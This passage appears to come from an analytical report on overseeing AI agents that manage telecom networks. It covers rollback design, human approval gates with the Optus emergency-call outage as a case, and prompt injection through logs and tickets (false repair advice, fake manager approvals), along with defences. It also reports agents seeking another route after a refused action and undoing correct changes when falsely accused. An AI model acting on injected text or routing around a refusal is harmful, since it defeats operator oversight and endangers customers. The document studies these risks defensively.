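| Class | Telecom example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading telemetry | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a draft that no router uses | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable at a known cost | Switching on extra capacity for a crowd | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
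| Hard to recover | Deleting a routing filter | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending customers' locations to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

Anything that affects whether a service is available counts as hard to recover. An agent would therefore need approval for many edits to the core, even if one command could restore the old settings. This seems right, because rollback leaves several kinds of damage behind:

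- A router that has crashed may need a restart, possibly by someone standing next to it.
- Records that programs wrote while a setting was wrong stay wrong until someone corrects them. At Telstra, some faults lasted for three days after staff isolated the clock with the wrong date.
- If a confirmed change has cut off remote access, nobody can send the command that would reverse it.
- An emergency call that failed has failed for good, even if the caller gets through later.

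Restoring settings is itself a change and can cause a new interruption. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a test of network configuration agents, gives an example with OSPF. One command in a valid configuration makes all of a router's interfaces passive, which stops the router from exchanging the short messages that show neighbours it is still there. A later command switches one interface back on. If an agent reapplies this configuration to a working router, that interface is briefly passive, and the router may lose contact with its neighbour and interrupt traffic, even though the final settings are the same as before.

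Rollback can also erase other people's work. Enns and colleagues warn that reversing a confirmed commit may remove changes made in other sessions, and they strongly recommend locking the configuration first. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar problem with text files. After an agent edited a file, someone else changed a different paragraph, and a program then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. The first, loading the saved file, erased the later work in all four trials. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left the file alone and deferred the decision. The third compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, which kept the later work every time. When both edits were on the same line, the third method also deferred the decision.

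They found the same danger in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. When a colleague saved a version after the agent's, the standard command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place. These were small tests on local files, but the risk is obvious for a router that several engineers and agents edit.

An operator can look for these problems before approving a change. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that works out the recovery steps before an agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect them. The reviewer could then check whether each step would still work if the core were down.

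### Who should trigger a rollback?

An agent knows what it changed and what it expected to happen, so it may be the first to recognise a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with information from its failed attempts. But an agent that chose a change because it misunderstood the network may misjudge the result for the same reason.

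Some proposed designs for radio networks let the same agent make a change and decide whether to undo it. In *Agentic AI for Mobile Network RAN Management and Optimization* (2025), a validation agent applies the change after a user approves it, measures the effect and decides whether to restore the old settings. Zhang and colleagues instead keep rollback outside the language model.

A reasonable arrangement would let the agent request a rollback at any time but let only a separate monitor confirm a change. In NETCONF, the program that sends a confirmed commit can attach a token to it, and any session that supplies the token can then confirm the change. If the program shares the token with the monitor but not with the agent, the agent can't confirm its own work. If the monitor crashes before confirming the change, the router reverses it at the deadline. However, a commit with a token survives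 a lost session, so a broken connection no longer causes an immediate reversal.

Whoever decides has to judge whether the change caused the fault. Let p be the probability that it did, H_keep the harm of leaving a bad change in place, and H_undo the harm of reversing a good one. Reversing the change does less expected harm when

p × H_keep > (1 − p) × H_undo

Suppose the probability p that a change is bad is 0.3, leaving a bad change in place would lose 100,000 customer-hours of service, and reversing a good one would lose 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The expected loss is 30,000 customer-hours if the change stays and 700 if it is reversed, so the monitor should reverse it even though it is probably harmless. This is why rollback is a sensible first response to trouble soon after a routine change.

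Reversing a change can do more harm if the change was itself a repair. For example, an agent might move traffic off a failing link, but calls keep failing because other equipment is affected too. A monitor might attribute the latest failures to the agent's change, since it came just before them, and put the traffic back on the failing link. If that would also cause 100,000 customer-hours of harm, the expected harm of reversing rises to 70,000 customer-hours, and the monitor should leave the change alone.

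Undoing only one of several changes can also be dangerous. Say an agent creates a backup route and then removes the main one. If calls start to fail and someone undoes only the first change, the network has neither route. Undoing the changes from latest to earliest restores the main route before removing the backup.

After a rollback, an agent also has to keep some of what it learned and drop the rest. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from when to roll back and where to resume. On a network, the agent should remember that an edit failed, or it may try the same edit again. But it should discard the routing table it read while that edit was live, because the table no longer describes the network.

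### Experiments on agents that undo their own actions

Research on agents rarely covers how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, calls rollback "the rarest capability". It distinguishes between correcting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The experiments below tested agents on cloud and business software rather than telecom networks.

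Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before each attempt, the system records the current state, s, and scores its severity:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. One agent then carries out a repair of up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher afterwards, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, a separate undo agent works through a list of the recorded actions and reverses them, starting with the latest. The system refuses any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

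Chen and colleagues tested three versions of an agent on 13 problems, using GPT-4o. The version that could undo a failed repair and try again solved nine. A version that retried without undoing anything solved three, and one that made a single attempt solved two. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a worse state, and later repairs seldom worked after that. The sample is small and the model is old, but the large gap suggests that undoing failed repairs helps an agent solve problems as well as limit damage.

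The guarantee is only that the system ends no worse than it began. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent returns it to 15. On a phone network, customers would have worse service in the meantime. The guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. A telecom operator can't easily meet either condition while engineers and other automation work on the same network.

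An agent may also lose track of what it has done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested recovery from faults that interrupt a change in simulated business systems. They ran every task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and counted recoveries only where the normal run had succeeded. These are the recovery rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks:

| When the fault struck | Retry the command | Check first, then retry |
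|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

In the last case, the change had succeeded but the agent hadn't detected this. Repeating the command could make the change twice, for example by charging a customer again. Checking the system first often prevented this. Likewise, if a command to a router times out, the agent should read the router's configuration before resending the command.

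Faults partway through an operation were much harder to handle. Checking first helped on only one of the four tasks. On another, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no permitted way to repair the damage. The telecom equivalent would be a change that has reached three of five routers when the connection fails.

Agents can also be slow to choose rollback. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes two runs in which a service had received a faulty software version and the right repair was to restore the previous one. One agent did so within three minutes, even though four other faults were active. The other, Claude Code, identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a third that a policy check rejected. It then rolled the software back, but too late for the repair to count. On a live network, an operator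 might avoid this delay by having the agent consider rollback first whenever a fault follows a recent change.

An agent can also wrongly undo a correct change. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone falsely tells them they made an error. In some of its tasks, an agent that believes the accusation may restore an older, defective version. In a network operations centre, a mistaken complaint during an outage could have the same effect, so a monitor should check the evidence for a fault before acting on a rollback request.

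### Reaching the network when it is down

If a bad change is already permanent, someone has to reach the equipment to reverse it. An independent management network, like the one Rogers built after its outage, makes this possible. It needs its own links, routers and power. At important sites, an operator can connect it to the routers' console ports, which accept commands even when the routers' normal connections have failed.

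Backup access can fail along with normal access, even over separate cables, if both depend on the same services. Engineers may reach a router but be unable to log in because the server that checks their passwords is behind the failed core. Name servers and saved configurations may be unreachable for the same reason. Facebook lost normal and backup access at once, so operators can't assume that the two will fail separately.

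An agent depends on more things than an engineer does. To reverse a change during an outage, it must reach its language model, the software that runs its tools, the service that issues its credentials, current telemetry and the saved configuration without going through the core.

An operator could give the agent a path to an outside model through another company's network, or run a smaller model in its own building, though the smaller model may be worse at diagnosing faults. An ordinary program that loads the last good configuration is probably more dependable for the rollback itself, because it needs no model. The agent can help find the cause if it is still working, and engineers can run the program if it isn't.

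To test recovery, the operator can shut down the core of an isolated copy of the network and ask the agent to restore a router. The operator should also shut down the usual login and name servers, and try the rollback program without the agent. The test should end with many simulated phones registering at once, because AT&T's experience suggests that recovery may take far longer than the rollback.

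## When does human approval stop a bad change?

Some damage remains even after a rollback, so operators would rather stop a bad change before it goes live, and many rely on a person to do it. Deutsche Telekom keeps human approval for critical changes, and AT&T builds mandatory checkpoints into its agents' work. But approval protects customers only if the approver notices what is wrong. In September 2025, three people reviewed a plan for work on the network of the Australian operator Optus, and none noticed that a step was missing. The work blocked most emergency calls through one part of the network for about 14 hours.

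### A step missing from the plan

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade the software on 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades succeeded, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. For the sixteenth, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the firewall during the work as a precaution. This meant locking a session border gateway, which voice calls pass through. A locked gateway refuses new calls, so engineers should first redirect traffic to another one. According to an Optus submission to the Senate, covered in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, Nokia staff chose an outdated procedure that left out the redirection, and three of their colleagues reviewed it.

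Kerry Schott led an independent review, which Optus published on 18 December 2025. Schott counted at least ten mistakes. Of 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, only 150 connected, according to the detailed summary of the review in TelSoc's *News and Events*. Rival networks carried 66 of those calls, and 84 found another path within Optus. (Optus's earlier submission had counted all 605 as failures.)

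Published death tolls differ because the count changed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus first linked four deaths to the outage, but later said police had told it that only two were linked. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

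People had many chances to stop the change or cut the outage short:

| When | Chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 September | An Optus engineer plans to isolate the firewall | The engineer checks with a colleague and approves the plan |
| 17 September | Three Nokia staff review the procedure | None notices the missing step |
| 17 September | Nokia tells Optus that work will start that night | Optus doesn't reply, and Nokia goes ahead |
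| 18 September, minutes after work starts | A first alert appears | Nokia puts it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | A second alert appears | Optus asks whether the firewall work caused it, but nobody investigates |
| After the change | Checks show call failures rising | Staff miss the rise |
| 10:13–14:11 | Five customers report that they can't reach Triple Zero | Call centre staff follow a script and don't pass the reports on |
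| 13:31 | The ambulance service notifies Optus | Optus tests emergency calls and declares a major incident at 13:51 |
| 14:20 | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway | Service returns within minutes |

The work order also lengthened the outage. Nokia locked the gateway one night but planned to upgrade the firewall the next. If Nokia had done both in one maintenance window, the gateway would have stayed locked for about six hours.

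### Why ordinary calls hid the fault

A phone has to register with a gateway before it can make calls. When Nokia locked the gateway, ordinary calls failed briefly, until the phones registered with a secondary gateway. Every emergency call needs a new registration, so each emergency caller's phone tried the locked gateway again and then had to select another gateway, operator or radio technology.

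Whether an emergency call connected over another network depended on the phone's software and the network's timers. Optus allowed a phone ten seconds to attempt an emergency call before it gave up and tried an alternative, while other Australian operators allow 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had shortened its timer to help certain Google phones retry after a failed emergency call, but during the outage the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another network. The timer can't be the whole explanation, because phones of the same model sometimes connected and sometimes didn't. Many calls needed 40 to 60 seconds to connect over another network, and Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long in silence.

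Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that telemetry showed nothing abnormal after the change and that the company didn't specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. But according to Schott's account, the checks after the change did show a problem, and Optus watched emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Telstra answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, but calls that fail on the way never appear on its call centre's screens, and iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra saw no sign of trouble either.

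Optus first told the government that up to ten calls were affected, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. So Optus didn't know what the change had done even after reversing it.

### Careless reviewers or a poor review?

Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and discipline, and said staff had not followed the correct process. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who locked the gateway was correctly following a procedure that three people had reviewed. It also criticises Schott for not explaining why the mistakes seemed reasonable to the people who made them. For example, an alert during planned work is often harmless.

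Both have a point. Nokia had a newer procedure, which it had used at the same exchange weeks earlier, and someone should have asked why this plan differed. But telling reviewers to take more care doesn't help them notice a missing step, because they can check every command in a plan without thinking of one that was left out. The engineer's caution may have made the plan more reassuring, since isolating equipment sounds safer than leaving it connected.

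Review failed differently in the other outages. At Rogers, several groups approved a plan containing the harmful deletion after a scoring algorithm had lowered its risk rating. At AT&T, nobody did the peer review that the company's procedures required. At Telstra, staff gave the work the highest risk rating but still approved it locally after an inadequate technical review. Only AT&T's failure would have been easy to prevent by enforcing the rule that someone must approve the change.

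### What fifteen successes prove

Nokia rated the Optus change "urgent" and "no impact", so it did not get a deeper engineering review. The equipment inventory also listed the firewall as low risk, and the senior board that examines dangerous changes never considered the change.

The earlier upgrades may have made those ratings look reasonable, but a short run of successes is weak evidence. After the five clean phases at Rogers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was still about 45%. After fifteen clean runs it would be about 18%, and an operator would need 299 to get it below 1%.

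Past successes can limit the estimated failure rate only if the runs were alike. At Optus, they weren't. None of the six previous upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment or locking a gateway. The step that did the damage therefore had no earlier successes from which to estimate a limit on its failure rate.

A risk score can also be wrong if it confuses how likely a change is to fail with how much harm a failure would do. Past successes are evidence only about the likelihood of failure. A gateway that carries emergency calls is just as important after 15 successful upgrades as before them. "No impact" is a reasonable description of the Optus work if everything goes to plan, but the people deciding how closely to review it needed to know what would happen if it failed.

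The people who plan a change often also supply the ratings that determine how it is reviewed, so if they misunderstand the change, it can skip the review that might have caught their mistake. A separate program could catch some of these errors. For example, it could have flagged that Nokia rated work "urgent" even though Optus had been preparing it since 5 August.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

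Accounts of the Optus outage describe decisions by people and mention no AI agent. Most of the direct evidence on how people respond to agents' requests comes from software development and office tasks, not network operations.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so tests with requests known to be dangerous are more informative. In tests that the software vendor Hyrax describes, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over time.

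Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, because it supports the company's decision to let software review most requests by default. The classifier's catch rate is hard to judge without its false alarm rate, since a program that blocked everything would catch 100%. But other research also finds that people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40% of those that went beyond the agent's task.

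One reason human approval can fail to stop a bad change is approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention after many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read the requests carefully.

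The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can affect even a rested person with only one request to consider. In a 2010 review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions didn't prevent it. Bilal and colleagues list fatigue and automation bias among the ways approval can fail in network operations, but found no long-term study of people supervising AI agents in that work. Network engineers may be more careful than programmers because the stakes are higher, but the three reviews at Optus suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on that.

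*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may keep approving requests out of habit or a need to keep moving, not because their trust has grown. An operator that relaxed an approval gate because engineers had accepted an agent's last 50 requests would repeat the mistake of lowering a risk score after a few successes.

### Twenty-one shifts a day

Careful review of every change also takes a lot of staff. If an agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, then

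1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours ≈ 21 eight-hour shifts

If changes were spread evenly over the day and night, seven reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, and each would be busy 99% of the time. Requests would queue whenever several arrived together. If each reviewer worked 220 shifts a year, the operator would need about 35 reviewers, and more if any changes needed a second opinion.

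Each person would review 48 changes per shift. After about that many requests, testers blocked only 5% of dangerous commands, though the comparison is rough because those requests were probably much quicker to answer. An operator could cut the review time to one minute per change and need only about two shifts, but a minute is hardly enough to find out which calls use a gateway.

Suppose instead that software handles 980 of the changes and people review the other 20 for an hour each. That takes 20 hours, or two and a half shifts, and gives each of those changes six times as much attention. However, it is hard to choose which changes people should review.

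### Gates set by possible harm

Whether a change needs human approval should depend on its worst plausible result, regardless of a good track record. A simple rule would require human approval for any change to equipment that carries emergency calls, and for any change that one command can't reverse. The Optus change would have met the first condition, whatever rating Nokia gave it. Small antenna tilts at the railway station would usually meet neither condition, provided the agent's permissions already prevent it from creating gaps in coverage.

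Such a rule needs an accurate record of what each piece of equipment does. Optus's inventory was wrong about the firewall, and Telstra's records were wrong about its timing card. An operator can reduce this risk by treating equipment as high risk until someone shows that it isn't.

A lack of reply shouldn't count as approval. Nokia went ahead after getting no reply from Optus. Zhang and colleagues want automated systems to fail safely when telemetry is missing, a tool is unavailable or the operator's intent is unclear. An unanswered request for confirmation should count as unclear intent. The agent can wait if the work is planned, but if it is repairing a live fault, it may need to call a second person because waiting also does harm.

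### Showing reviewers the effects

Most approval requests give the reviewer very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and finds that the most common one shows the raw command on a single line. Users see more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison or a summary of the whole plan, much less often. A command that looks routine can hide its effect, for instance when it runs a script whose contents the reviewer never sees.

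For a network, the request could describe what will happen to customers. Suppose an agent asks to lock a gateway like the one at Regency Park. A command such as "lock gateway 7" tells the reviewer almost nothing. A more useful request would say:

- **Calls now using this gateway:** ordinary and emergency calls from four states and territories.
- **Traffic redirected before the lock:** none.
- **Ordinary calls after the lock:** phones register with another gateway.
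- **Emergency calls after the lock:** unknown, no test on record.
- **Difference from the last six upgrades:** none of them locked a gateway.

The wording is invented, but the facts come from the Optus case. The second line lets a reviewer see that a step is missing. The fourth line would be enough to stop the work, even though nobody could have predicted exactly how each phone would behave.

A separate program should produce this description from the configuration and live traffic. If the agent writes it, a misunderstanding that led to a bad change will probably also lead to a reassuring description. A fluent explanation may also worsen automation bias.

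The reviewer can also approve a list of the alerts that the work should cause. At Optus, staff could plausibly explain the first alert as a side effect of the work, because nobody had written down what to expect. With a list, any alert not on it would halt the work and start a rollback. An agent that monitors its own change needs the same list, or it may explain an unexpected alert the same way.

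Reviewers also need to see the combined effect of a plan's steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies approval requests organised around consequences, because an action that is harmless alone can complete a harmful sequence.

A refusal has to cover the effect of an action as well as the action itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another approach after someone denies a request. If an engineer refuses to let an agent lock a gateway, the agent might shut down the gateway's network connection instead, which would block the same calls. The refusal should bar any action that stops the gateway from accepting calls.

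### Second reviewers with different evidence

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all read the same document. Suppose that 40% of harmful faults aren't visible in the written plan, and that each reviewer misses half of the visible ones, independently of the others. (These figures are invented.) The share of faults that get through is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5^r

for *r* reviewers. One reviewer lets 70% through and three let 47.5% through. Even ten would let through slightly more than 40%.

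To get below that, someone has to look at different evidence. One reviewer could read the plan. A second, who hasn't seen it, could list what the equipment carries and what has to happen before it goes out of service. A third could compare the plan with the last successful one. At Optus, either the second or the third reviewer would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

Software can also review changes. If a classifier caught 89% of harmful changes and a tired person caught 13.6% of the rest, the person would only reduce the share that gets through from 11% to about 9.5%. A person who spent an hour studying the predicted effects might catch many more. The 89% comes from programming commands, though, so an operator would have to measure the rate again for network changes.

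An operator can test its human reviewers in the same way, by occasionally slipping a harmful plan into the queue and blocking its execution if someone approves it. Reviewers may dislike these tests, but without them the operator knows how often reviewers approve changes but not how often they catch bad ones.

### Approving a class of actions in advance

Where an automated system makes hundreds of small adjustments, as T-Mobile US's does at big events, engineers can approve a class of actions once, when they have time to think about it. For example, they might allow an agent to tilt any antenna in one district by up to one degree, at most three times a night, until the end of the month.

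The available evidence suggests that people may write such rules poorly. In the experiment on agents that exceed their task, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than those who reviewed actions as they came up. This is an initial sample with only 16 people in the group that wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. Participants in that group also approved 67% of the unwanted actions that their rules left for them to review. That doesn't prove that writing rules makes people less careful, because their rules had already determined which actions they would see.

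Network engineers could do better than individual users by testing a rule before relying on it. They can run it against a list of harmful changes, including those from past outages, to see which it would allow. The choices a tool offers also matter. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when a tool offered them suitable limits to choose from. An "Always Allow" button with no end date or limit on quantity makes it easy to create a rule that nobody would have written deliberately.

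### When is a delay worth it?

Supporters of autonomy can object that requiring human approval removes the speed that makes agents useful. Anthropic reports that users of its automatic approval setting complete about 25% more code changes, though people who choose that setting may have been more productive anyway.

The cost of waiting depends on the job. Optus had been preparing its upgrade for six weeks, so another hour of review would have cost almost nothing. It's different when customers are already without service. A review then does more good than harm only if

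p × d × H > D

where *p* is the probability that the change is harmful, *d* the probability that the reviewer catches it, *H* the harm it would do, and *D* the harm from the delay.

Suppose an agent proposes a repair in the core network while 10,000 customers have no service. A ten-minute review costs them about 1,667 customer-hours. The repair has a 1% chance of causing an outage of a million customer-hours. (These figures are invented, apart from the two lower catch rates, which come from the tests of programming commands.)

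| Reviewer's chance of catching a harmful change | Harm prevented on average | Harm from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 13.6% | 1,360 | 1,667 |
| 5% | 500 | 1,667 |

An approval gate that is worth having with a good reviewer does harm when the reviewer is tired. In this example, if the operator can't give the reviewer enough time and information to do better than 13.6%, customers would be better off if the operator removed the gate and put the effort into automated checks and limits.

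Requiring approval for an antenna tilt does more harm than good, even with a good reviewer. If a bad tilt would lose customers 500 hours of good service, a review that catches half of the bad tilts saves an average of 2.5 customer-hours per tilt, while 300 people at a crowded station lose 50 customer-hours of good service waiting for it. The objection to approval is therefore strong for small, frequent adjustments and weak for planned work on the core. For urgent core repairs, engineers can recover some of the lost time by reviewing likely repairs before a fault occurs. During an outage, they then only have to confirm that the situation matches the one they planned for.

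## Can attackers or other agents mislead a network agent?

An outsider can mislead an AI agent without breaking into anything, by putting false text where the agent will read it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, planted false explanations in the logs of three test systems. In 90% of trials, the agents managing those systems proposed the harmful repair the researchers wanted. Agents can also do damage without an attacker, for example when one switches off a cell that another needs.

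### Why text in a log can steer an agent

A language model receives the operator's task in the same stream of text as evidence such as log entries and customer complaints, so it has to work out which text to obey. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by writing text meant to change what the model does. The injection is indirect if the attacker leaves the text in a ticket, document or log for the agent to read.

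Telemetry contains a lot of text that outsiders wrote, such as the usernames that servers often record when they reject a login. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a position paper in favour of such agents, points out that a radio-network agent also reads text from several vendors' systems and from data about customers' phones. Older AI models in these networks took only a fixed set of numbers, which an attacker could falsify but could not use to insert written instructions. The paper warns that an injection at the edge of the network could spread to the core if one protocol connects the agent to both, though it does not test this.

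Text can mislead an agent even when no attacker is involved. An outdated wiki misled an AI tool and led to one of Amazon's retail incidents.

### A false repair in the logs

The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments had no special access and knew only what the systems revealed to the public. The attacker made requests that failed, which put text of the attacker's choice into the error records. This text included a plausible cause for the errors and a recommended repair that would leave the system open to a break-in, such as going back to a software version with a known flaw.

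Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Current models may resist the attack better, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

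Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten cruder, standard prompt injections on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. The successful text gave the agent an easy way to finish its task rather than telling it to abandon the task, which may be why the text also got past three existing tools for detecting prompt injection.

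Some agents made the false diagnosis more convincing. One looked up the exact version of the server software and added it to its report. A reviewer at an approval gate who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the report.

### Keeping outsiders' words away from the agent

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes the attacker's words before the agent sees them. During setup, the defender sends a harmless marker word through the system's public interfaces and checks where it appears in the telemetry. A program then replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused hundreds of errors. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks with this defence, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well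 as before.

This approach should suit network alarms that have a fixed format. It can fail if the defender overlooks a place where outsiders can write, or if an entry has no regular structure. Trouble tickets are harder still, because the outsider's words may be the evidence the agent needs. If a customer writes that calls drop on a certain bridge, a neutral label would hide that fact. An operator could have a model without any tools turn each complaint into a form with a place, a time and a symptom, and let the agent read only the form. A false complaint could still send the agent to the wrong bridge, but it would be much harder for an attacker to get a command to the agent.

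### Fake approvals in tickets

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested prompt injection on network tasks. In each scenario, an agent received a legitimate job and a piece of text, such as a ticket, an alert or a chat message, and chose one tool to use. Eighty scenarios contained an attack. Half of these were blunt commands to ignore the rules, and the others were more plausible, such as a fake approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a vendor. Ten further scenarios contained a real, approved change. Three small models attempted them all:

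| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Written warning to the model | 25.6% | 100% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the approval record | 0% | 100% |

Without a defence, the plausible attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time and the blunt ones 67.5%. Marking the untrusted text helped some models far more than others. With the text marked, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks, but Qwen2.5 still did so in 48.75%. An operator that relies on this defence would have to retest it whenever the model changed.

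The gate in the last row is an ordinary program. When the agent proposes a configuration change, the gate looks it up in the operator's change-management system and compares the device, edit, tool and maintenance window with the approved ones. Writing in a ticket that a manager has approved the change has no effect, because the gate doesn't read the ticket.

The perfect score partly follows from the design, since none of the attacks came with a valid approval record. Shayoni and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter those records. The gate also doesn't stop false text from leading an agent to draft a bad change that a person then approves. The test used mock tools, and its models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the 82.5% probably overstates how often the same text would mislead a current model. Still, a program outside the model seems to separate data from instructions much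 more reliably than the model does.

### Checking a claim against other evidence

An agent could also look for independent evidence before acting on a log entry. Neither study measured how well this works, but Pasquini and colleagues' experiments show two ways it could fail.

Checking a log entry against other data may not expose an attack, for two reasons. First, the symptoms may be real. The attacker had caused a surge of errors, so an agent that checked the error count would have found that it matched the log. The count was evidence that something was wrong, but not evidence for the stated cause or repair. Second, one attacker can produce many matching entries. On the social network, 120 requests left the planted text in 29 telemetry entries. An agent that treated each entry as separate evidence would make the same mistake as Telstra's equipment, which accepted a wrong date because many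 clocks had copied it.

Evidence helps most when it comes from a source the attacker can't write to and bears on the cause of the problem. If a log entry points to an outdated software version, the agent can check the vendor's list of compatible versions and try the repair on an isolated copy. Deutsche Telekom's event agent already appears to do this kind of check, since it compares online posts, which anyone can write, with the load on nearby antennas. Posts about a fake festival wouldn't by themselves add to that load. An attacker with enough devices could fake the load too, but that takes more effort than writing a post.

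### What access to a carrier is worth

Some attackers will work hard to get into telecom networks. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecom companies, in a campaign widely known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

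In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries published a joint advisory on related intrusions. It describes attackers who targeted the large backbone routers of telecom providers, mostly through publicly known flaws. They changed router settings to keep long-term access and used trusted connections to move into other networks.

These official accounts describe break-ins to equipment, not manipulated AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference. An agent that can edit thousands of routers already has the access these attackers worked to get, so someone who could manipulate it would not need to steal its password.

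A spy would also want changes that work without disconnecting anyone, such as sending a copy of some traffic elsewhere or letting one more address log in to a router. Every invariant about whether calls and data get through would still hold, so operators also need security invariants, such as a fixed list of addresses that may reach the management network. An intruder who already controls a router can also falsify its measurements and logs, which AIOpsShield can't handle.

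Pasquini et al. and Shayoni et al. worked on test systems, and neither study reports an attack on an agent in a live telecom network. The studies are therefore evidence that such attacks can work, but not that they are happening. An operator might have trouble recognising an attack, because the records would show the operator's own agent making a change from its own account.

### Two agents and one cell

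Agents can also mislead each other by accident, because each one changes the measurements the others act on. This is a growing concern in Open RAN, a design for radio networks that lets an operator combine equipment and control software from different vendors. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes Open RAN's two main kinds of control application. xApps react within 10 milliseconds to a second, while rApps work on longer timescales. Some of these applications use language models, but many are much simpler programs. A dense network could eventually run hundreds of them.

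Suppose that cells A and B cover the same shopping street, and each can carry 100 units of traffic. An energy agent switches B off when the average load is below 50%. A capacity agent switches B on when the load on A is above 70%. One evening, the street produces 80 units of traffic. (All these figures are invented.)

| Cells on | Load on each | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | The energy agent switches B off |
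| A | 80% | The capacity agent switches B on |
| A and B | 40% | The energy agent switches B off again |

Either agent would stop making changes if it ran alone, but together they keep switching cell B off and on, even though both follow their rules correctly. If each waits five minutes before acting, B goes off six times an hour, and its phones have to move to cell A each time. If B is the only cell that reaches a side street, people there have no service for half the evening and may be unable to call for help.

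The loop occurs whenever the traffic *T* satisfies

c < T < 2e

where *e* is the energy agent's threshold and *c* the capacity agent's. With thresholds of 50 and 70, that means any traffic between 70 and 100 units. Lowering the energy agent's threshold to 35 removes the loop, because A alone can then always carry the remaining traffic without triggering the capacity agent.

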